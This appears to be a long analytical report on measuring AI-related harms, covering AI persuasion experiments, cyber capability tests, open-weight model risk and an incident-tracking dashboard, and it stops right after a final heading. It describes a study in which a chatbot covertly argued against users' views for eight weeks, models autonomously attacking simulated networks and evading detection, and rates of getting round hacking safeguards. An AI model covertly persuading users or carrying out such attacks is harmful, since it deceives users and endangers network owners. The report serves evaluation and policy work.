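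Large raw numbers can also overstate people's exposure to disinformation. Facebook reported that Russian trolls' posts may have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Likes and shares are a poor guide to exposure too, because people share different things from what they read. In one American study, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

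Budak and colleagues conclude that researchers and platforms should focus on the heavily exposed minority, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest there. That is sensible if the worry is violence or harassment. In elections, though, a thousand views among heavily exposed people probably change fewer votes than a thousand among the undecided, because heavily exposed people tend to hold extreme opinions already. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and nearly all of it predates widespread use of chatbots.

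### How persuasive AI can be

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, because researchers decide who receives the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

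The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message the model had written. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

The number of checkable factual claims in the conversation was the strongest predictor of success. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point, and training mattered more. The researchers used records of earlier conversations to build a system that chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Somebody with modest resources could therefore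 build a persuasive system without a company's safeguards.

The models were generally less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims. An AI campaign could therefore change many minds with mostly true statements and add little to a count of false ones.

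*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, so the advantage probably depends on how much information a model can deliver in a few minutes.

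The effects faded, however. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone hoping to change an election result would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions that people signed with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral chat in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

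The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but the second experiment gave a similar result. In that experiment, the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. A survey of beliefs may therefore miss part of the AI's effect on behavior.

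### From paid volunteers to the public

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and were earning money for it. To estimate the effect on the public, one needs to know how many people would have such a conversation at all:

average effect on the public = share who take part × average effect on those who take part

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured the first term with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, as in their survey experiment, the campaign would gain about 44 votes for every 100,000 people who saw the advertisement.

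Even that assumes that people who click on an advertisement respond like paid volunteers. Chen and colleagues found that volunteers engaged more with the chatbot, so the real effect could be smaller.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48–$74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary video advertising. But they assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. Using the median estimate of 14%, video would cost about $7 per voter.

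The best test of ordinary use so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation like those in earlier studies.

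Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with quiet persuasion, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Limited reach explains only part of the gap. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings. Treatment raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

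The rest of the gap probably reflects both weaker arguments and the fading of their effect over time. The quiet version used a median of 54 words about basic income per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open version, and participants answered the final survey days or weeks after many of those conversations. The treated group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so arguing harder could drive users away.

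A determined company might still achieve more. It could train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions, and its users would not know they were in a study. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions and paid participants to chat at least ten times a week. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than it would be in a real election.

### When the records change

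Tracking any of this over time requires comparable records, and several have deteriorated. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and Livernoche and colleagues had to pay for the data they used. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow the spread of public posts. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users.

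Meta's figure of less than 1% came from fact-checkers' ratings, so nobody can calculate the same figure for later American elections. If fact-checkers rate half as many posts, they will probably find fewer fakes even if the number in circulation doubles. Stockwell's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a Turing Institute proposal to require platforms to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urges platforms to renew the election-safety commitments they made in 2024.

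Takedown counts are also hard to interpret. Meta took down around 20 new covert influence operations in 2024. That number depends on how many operations exist and how many of them Meta's investigators find, so cutting the investigators' budget could lower it even while operations increased.

Operators also move when a platform blocks them. Clegg reports that Doppelganger, a large network of fake news websites, mostly stopped posting links on Meta's apps before the US election, but that many of its brands stayed active on X and Telegram. Meta had exposed more than 6,000 of the network's web addresses since 2022, and the operators quickly replaced many of them. A researcher who watched only Facebook would have seen a real fall there and missed the activity on other platforms.

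Private conversations are even harder to count. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to exchange text messages with the public. These messages don't appear in public feeds, so detectors and fact-checkers normally won't encounter them.

Operators can also try to influence the sources that chatbots draw on. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about this practice, which marketers call generative engine optimization. A fake article might get only ten page views from human readers and still shape the answers that a chatbot gives to thousands of people. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect changes in a chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions. This method would also detect changes caused by fake articles if the questions covered the right subject.

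### Were the fears exaggerated?

The sceptics' strongest argument is that a shortage of fakes never limited disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people seek out claims that fit their existing beliefs, and that a crude edit often satisfies them. Additional fakes therefore compete for the same audience. Warnings about disinformation also followed the release of new AI models in 2019 and 2023, but the predicted consequences did not. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

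Later evidence supports some of this. The Canadian fakes were numerous but got few views, and in the American field experiment even a capable chatbot had trouble getting a chance to persuade people. The argument from cost is weaker. Perhaps anyone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items by hand for a few hundred dollars, but without AI, a person has to take part in every two-way conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters £30 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £7 before bonuses. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents for a chatbot to hold a shorter one.

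Disinformation may still do harm when its audience already agrees with it. In the petition experiments, AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not support the cause, but it changed behaviour mainly among those who did. If the same is true of elections, deepfakes that only reinforce partisan divides could still affect who donates, protests or votes. However, the experiments tested conversations with consenting adults, and a fake image in a news feed may have much less effect.

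The other reply to the sceptics is that AI systems were weaker during the 2024 elections. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.8. The recorded cases from 2024 were also mostly images, audio and video, which cannot answer a voter's objections. A low count from that year is therefore a poor guide to how much current models could persuade people who are willing to listen.

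The number of votes a chatbot could gain depends on how many people talk to it as well as on how persuasive it is. At the response rate of the Meta advertisement, doubling the effect of each conversation from five points to ten would raise the gain from 44 votes per 100,000 people to 88. Raising the share of people who hold a conversation from 0.9% to 9% would raise it to about 450, even if the chatbot were no more persuasive. Exposure is therefore the more important quantity to watch, and it is still low for elections. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

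Repeating the eight-week experiment with newer models would help settle the dispute. If the sceptics are right that attention is the main limit, the effect should stay close to 0.034 standard deviations as models improve. If the effect grows even though people raise politics no more often, the low counts of 2024 were a poor basis for reassurance.

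## What capability tests show about future harm

Researchers can test hacking ability much as they test persuasion, under conditions they arrange, without waiting for somebody to cause harm. Such a test measures part of the hazard directly, and its result doesn't depend on how many computers have the latest patch or how many victims complain. But the researchers' choices of target, budget and instructions affect how much the result reveals about real attacks.

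There are four main designs:

| Design | Held constant | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scored hacking tasks | The task, the budget and the definition of success | The other steps of an attack |
| Exercises on simulated networks | The network, the starting point and the goal | Usually live defenders and real users |
| Tests on real software flaws | The software and the goal | Reaching the victim's computer, and profiting afterwards |
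| Trials of people with and without AI help | The task and, through random assignment, the mix of people | Months of practice, choice of victim and fear of arrest |

All four leave out motive, because the researchers tell the model or the participant to attack. Many also leave out access limits, since researchers often test a model without the safeguards on its public version.

### From single tasks to whole networks

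The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives models tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

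Time horizons have been growing faster than AISI first thought. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated they were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

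Real intrusions chain together many such tasks, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

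AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. A model with a true success rate as low as 78% could plausibly succeed in 12 out of 12 runs, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be chance. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

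Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the exercise's network, Zero Energy, had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in.

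That last limitation matters less than it may seem, because criminals can buy access to hacked networks. Darkweb IQ reported an average price of $439 for early 2026, so access and a median run would together cost about $600. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker. The attacker would still need a version of the model without safeguards, and a victim who didn't notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took.

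Evading detection is also where the newest models have improved least. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of short task. Success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. If an attack required one success of each kind, and the chances were independent, its chance of success would rise from 41% to 52%. Any further increase would have to come from better evasion, so an attack on a monitored network could remain difficult even for a model with perfect scores on the other two skills.

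### Tests on real software

Irregular's largest test used current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser. People were using this software, so the flaws were not artefacts of the test.

Neither model completed any challenge in the top difficulty class, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI's rating. One way a model can qualify as "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's criteria is to be able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results evidence that both Astra models can do this. The disagreement may be mostly about what "hardened" means.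 A network that follows standard good practice is harder to attack than most, but much easier to attack than the best-protected systems.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger test on Linux, in which AI agents looked for flaws, checked them, wrote exploits and drafted patches. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724, and produced 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploit.

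Each of the 948 exploits works only for someone who can already run programs on the target computer, so an attacker would need another method to gain that access. An attacker with one reliable exploit also gains little from the other 947 until a patch disables the first. The number matters more to defenders, who have to block all of them. The test does show that an exploit for a real flaw can now cost less than many companies pay for a day of expert help, at least for organisations with access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

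Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and progress can be much clearer in one than in the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic found a similar jump when it gave its models known flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181.

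Epoch AI had no test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at 21 large organisations, where the number of serious flaws published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a surge in spending, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic for Project Glasswing, so the count reflects effort as well as ability. If the organisations had tripled their spending on the search, which is only a guess, flaws found per dollar would have risen by just 21% (3.62/3 = 1.21).

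The program curl, which other AI tools had already searched, allows a partial check. Mythos Preview initially found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That advantage would still help both attackers and defenders, since both have to decide which leads to pursue.

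### People with and without AI help

A model's test score does not show how much the model helps a person who might have succeeded without it. To measure this, researchers can give two groups the same task and let only one use AI. The difference between their success rates is called uplift.

Estimating harm from uplift requires knowing how many people want to attack, which an uplift trial can't measure. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 30% among novices and from 70% to 75% among experts. If 10,000 novices and 1,000 experts each attempt one attack, AI adds 2,500 successful attacks by novices and 50 by experts. If only 100 novices want to attack, AI adds 25 successful attacks by novices, fewer than the 50 it adds by experts. Uplift trials also become less informative as models become more independent, because the user's skill hardly matters when a model can take over a network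 by itself.

Phishing trials use a related design, but they randomise the emails and measure the recipients' behaviour. In the best-known trial, now dated, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Of those sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked on a link. The share was 54% for emails that an AI system had personalised after researching each recipient online, and also 54% for emails by human experts.

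With only about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% was roughly 20 points either way, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. Because the experts matched the AI, the advantage both had over the generic email probably came from the personal detail. AI reduced the amount of work, since a criminal could now send personalised emails to thousands of people without researching any of them.

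In 2025, the news agency Reuters sent 108 older volunteers phishing emails written by several commercial chatbots, and about 11% clicked. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that chatbots could write usable phishing emails but not that criminals who used them would do better. Even after a click, the victim still has to give up a password or send money, and a bank may block the payment. The test also used models much weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to how persuasive such emails could now be.

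### Scores that understate ability

Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. When AISI measures time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text that the model reads or writes) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and finds that the best models would probably improve with even more. It also gives the models fairly simple tools. A patient attacker with better tools and a bigger budget could get better results from the same model.

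A model can also improve without changing its name. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range the earlier version had not solved, in three of ten attempts. An estimate of the model's abilities based on the first result would have been out of date within weeks.

Tests cause a different error when they saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for further progress to show up. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. A model that could handle a week's work would get the same score on those tasks, so the trend line would appear to level off even if models kept improving.

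The highest achievable score on a test isn't always 100%, so a model may have less room to improve than its score suggests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit real flaws. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65% of the flaws in the test can be exploited in the required way. If that estimate is right and OpenAI used the standard version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had already exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that could be exploited that way.

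GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an easier test, ExploitBench, so OpenAI also tested it on a version built from flaws of the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones in its training data, in which case the old score overstated its ability to deal with unfamiliar flaws. Once a model gets the top score, a test can't show further improvement, and it may also overstate the model's skill. Researchers therefore have to keep replacing tests, and to run old models on the new ones so they can tell whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test.

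### Why exploitation has not grown as fast as ability

Real-world attacks have grown much less than these results might suggest. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, although other counts that extend into the autumn show faster growth. The gap has four plausible explanations, and several could be partly right.

The tests may overstate what models can do in practice. The lack of defenders in the tests, the flat evasion scores and the failures against the best-protected systems all support this. Hacking tests also leave out other parts of a crime. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 60 hours per victim on hacking and 40 on choosing targets, negotiating and laundering the money. If AI makes the hacking 20 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 43, so the gang can attack only 2.3 times as many victims. However, the idea that tests overstate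 ability is more convincing for complete attacks on well-run companies than for individual software flaws. Irregular and OpenAI found flaws in real software, and many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

A second possibility is that access limits are working. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a policy that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but with safeguards. In a test of attempts to get round them, they refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would still succeed at least once about half the time, though repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice and block the account.

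Criminals can avoid such controls by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Until recently these were much weaker. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could not produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of 41 known flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. Criminals therefore had no unrestricted model with this skill in the first half of 2026, which is good evidence that access limits played a part.

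That protection is temporary. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's best model from June on three new cyber ranges, although neither model completed the hardest range.

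Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill probably came from being better at programming in general, which a developer can't remove without making the product worse. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

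The third explanation is that defenders had a head start. They had Mythos Preview months before anything similar was available to download, and OpenAI's agents drafted a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws. OpenAI also says that engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used one of its models to build an automated system for finding flaws in less than a day, when they would expect the work to take several weeks by hand. The head start must have prevented some attacks, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because by early November software maintainers had released patches for fewer than 2% of Glasswing's findings.

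Finally, the harm may still be coming. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing records and tests from different periods. VulnCheck's count stops in June, while the Zero Energy and Linux results date from October and November. Attackers also need time to adopt new tools, and Google reported only in November that it had caught some using AI to turn patches into exploits without human involvement. More than 100 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, evidently expect a delay. They signed an open letter in August urging organisations to strengthen their defences while they still could, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus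 for all organisations".

Access limits and delay together seem the most likely explanation for the first half of 2026, because few criminals could have used the strongest models. But delay could account for any period of low harm, so that explanation needs a deadline. If access was the main obstacle, the number of exploited flaws should rise noticeably in the year after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, after allowing for better detection and the growing number of published flaws.

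If no such rise occurs, the next step would be to compare attacks on software that defenders have thoroughly searched for flaws using AI with attacks on software they have neglected. If attacks stayed rare only in the first group, that would suggest that defenders had fixed the flaws before criminals could exploit them. Few attacks in either group would suggest that the tests had overstated what criminals could do, or that criminals were making enough money from stolen passwords to have little use for the new tools.

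## How a risk dashboard can separate capability from damage

Comparisons like that require someone to record attackers' abilities, targets' defences and the resulting damage separately, and in the same way every quarter. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) develop part of a method for doing this. They estimate the number of chances for harm separately from the harm itself, then classify each case as escalating, mitigating, concentrating or receding, the categories described at the start. Of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals they surveyed, 42 said they would use such results on a dashboard if they could trust them.

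### Turning a worry into a countable question

To answer "Is AI making fraud worse?", an analyst must first decide whose losses to count and what to compare them with. Mengesha and colleagues have analysts fill in a template: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject is whoever is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to harm, and the risk event is something an analyst can count. One of their questions is how many people in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support receive, in a calendar year, responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm or fail to discourage them.

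The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. At the top tier, an authoritative source publishes the number, as with the crash reports that American regulators require for self-driving cars. At the second, the analyst builds an estimate from partial sources, such as a survey combined with census data. The third relies on expert judgement. The fourth is to abstain and label the case "unclassifiable", which the method requires if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The database search supports no trend if fewer than three incidents match the question in either period.

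Each category has a recommended response: urgent attention for escalating cases, close monitoring for mitigating ones, targeted protection for concentrating ones, and no change of strategy for receding ones.

### Fewer harmful responses per conversation, but more in total

In the chatbot case, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of relevant conversations, those in which the harm could have occurred, rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of harm therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as mitigating. That label depends on the growth in relevant conversations. If there had been fewer than 6.7 million of them in the second period, the same 4 million harmful conversations would have meant a rising rate.

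They give "mitigating" a confidence of 58.6%. To calculate this, they attach an uncertainty factor to each of the four estimates. A factor of 2 means there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many possible sets of values and classifies each set. Working backwards through the published formulas, about 82% of the draws must have come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating, and 4% as too close to flat to classify. The final step reduces the score when the draws disagree about direction:

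(0.82 − 0.14) × 0.82/(0.82 + 0.14) ≈ 0.58

The score is therefore deliberately cautious. On the same assumptions, the chance that the rate of harmful responses fell at all is about 84%.

Those assumptions matter more than the score's exact value. The score would be the same if each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.8, but it would drop below 25% if each could be wrong by a factor of three. The calculation also treats errors in the four estimates as independent. A flawed source used for both years would probably distort both in the same direction, making the trend more reliable than the score implies. Uncertainty factors also cannot correct for a poor definition of a harmful response.

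A version of the paper dated April 2026 reached the opposite conclusion on nearly the same question. It counted people instead of conversations, and estimated that 64 million Americans used chatbots for emotional support in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. Matching incidents in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 55 over the same period, much faster than the number of users, so that version labelled the case "escalating". News coverage of chatbots and suicide probably grew as well, which makes the incident count a weak measure of harm. The later estimate looks more sensible, but the label is not yet a sound basis for policy because it changed when the sources did.

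Self-driving cars are an easier case because companies have to report crashes, but the change in the crash rate still depends heavily on mileage estimates. The April version estimated that autonomous vehicles drove 78 million miles in the US in 2024 and 156 million in 2025. With 526 and 975 reported crashes, the rate fell by about 7%. In the later version, which uses new mileage estimates, the rate fell by 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, with 91% confidence in "mitigating".

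### Attacks nobody can count

The method works less well for deliberate misuse. For the question of how many large financial companies suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks, Mengesha and colleagues turned to the annual breach study by the telecoms company Verizon. In that study, breaches at large financial companies fell by 57% in a year, from 117 to 50. But breaches in the whole financial sector rose by 40%, from 927 to 1,300, and in most of them the company's size was unknown. The mix of organisations that supply Verizon with data also changes every year. The researchers treat the fall as noise, and they leave the case unclassified because nobody knows how many attacks these companies face.

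Deepfake investment scams can't be classified either, in this case because both the number of victims and people's exposure are too uncertain. Harm has probably risen, since complaints of investment fraud to the FBI grew from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but estimates of the number of people harmed in the 2025 cases range from 23 to 970,166. Security companies report steep growth in deepfakes, including a 1,300% rise in attempted deepfake fraud against call centres, but these figures don't measure how often ordinary people see fake investment offers.

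Mengesha and colleagues think exposure has more likely than not grown faster than harm, which would make these scams a mitigating case. In April they called the scams escalating because they used the roughly 249 million American adults with internet or phone access as the denominator. That number hardly changes from year to year, so any growth in fraud looks like a growing danger to each person.

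The April classification of voice-clone fraud as escalating has the same weakness. Its denominator was the number of adults who receive calls or voice messages from unknown parties, which was also nearly flat. Suppose that criminals make three times as many cloned calls and defraud twice as many people. The harm per adult has doubled, but the harm per cloned call has fallen by a third. The per-adult figure is more useful for planning victim support, while the per-call figure is better for judging whether people have learned to hang up. Calculating the per-call figure requires a count of cloned calls, which nobody has.

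### What harm per exposure still mixes together

Even with perfect data, harm per exposure would depend on both the attacker's skill and the strength of the defence. Suppose an attack on an undefended target succeeds 10% of the time and defences stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so 5% of attacks cause harm. A year later, better tools have doubled the success rate against undefended targets to 20%, but defences now stop 80% of those attacks, so the harm rate is 4%. If the number of attacks has also fallen slightly, exposure and harm per exposure are both down and the case counts as "receding", even though anyone without the defence is now twice as likely to be harmed when attacked.

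Mengesha and colleagues use "hazard" to mean harm per unit of exposure, so the hazard in this example has fallen by their definition, though it has grown in the disaster planners' sense. The researchers warn that people could use a "receding" label to justify inaction when the improvement comes from measures worth keeping, and that incident data are of little help in anticipating harms that haven't happened yet. But they also advise that receding cases may not need further intervention, and a regulator can't tell from the grid when that advice is wrong.

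### Seven rows

A fuller dashboard would keep the grid's two trends and add separate measures of attackers and defences. It might have seven rows:

| Row | Possible measure | Source | Usual delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of a fixed set of attack tasks that the best model completes | Government and independent testers | Weeks | Tests differ from real attacks |
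| Access | The same score for the best model anyone can download, and the cost of running it | The same testers, published prices | Days to weeks | Stolen accounts and private models |
| Attempts | Attacks on a fixed group of monitored targets, including failures | Banks, security companies, AI developers | Days to months | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Exposure | People or systems that attackers can reach | Internet scans, surveys | Days to a year | Choice of denominator |
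| Defence | Share of staged attacks that targets stop, using the same methods each time | Security exercises | Months | Volunteers may be better defended than others |
| Realized damage | Victims and money lost, with the largest losses listed separately | Complaints, bank records, surveys | Months to more than a year | Late or missing reports |
| Reporting coverage | Share of known victims who appear in the official record | Victim surveys | A year or more | Small samples |

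The capability row is the easiest to fill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes models progressing from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to some tasks in 2025 that typically require ten years' experience. AISI's tests have limits, chiefly the lack of live defenders, so the row should include the test conditions alongside the score.

Access needs its own row because the same model can pose very different dangers depending on who can use it and how. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, explains that Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more extensive filters to block dangerous requests. Fable 5 is on general sale, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A capability test of the underlying model would give both the same score. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International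 Settlements, which serves central banks, argues that AI's medium-term effect on cyber risk depends on who can get the most advanced tools, whether they have the computing power to run them, and what their economic incentives are.

A quarterly dashboard should date its damage figures and mark the newest ones as provisional, because incidents can be reported months later. Abraham and colleagues found that reports on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database came an average of 170 days after the event, or nearly two quarters.

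Publishers are most likely to leave out the last row. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before a database counts it. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of cases got through each stage, only about 12% would reach the total (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12).

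### An invented quarter

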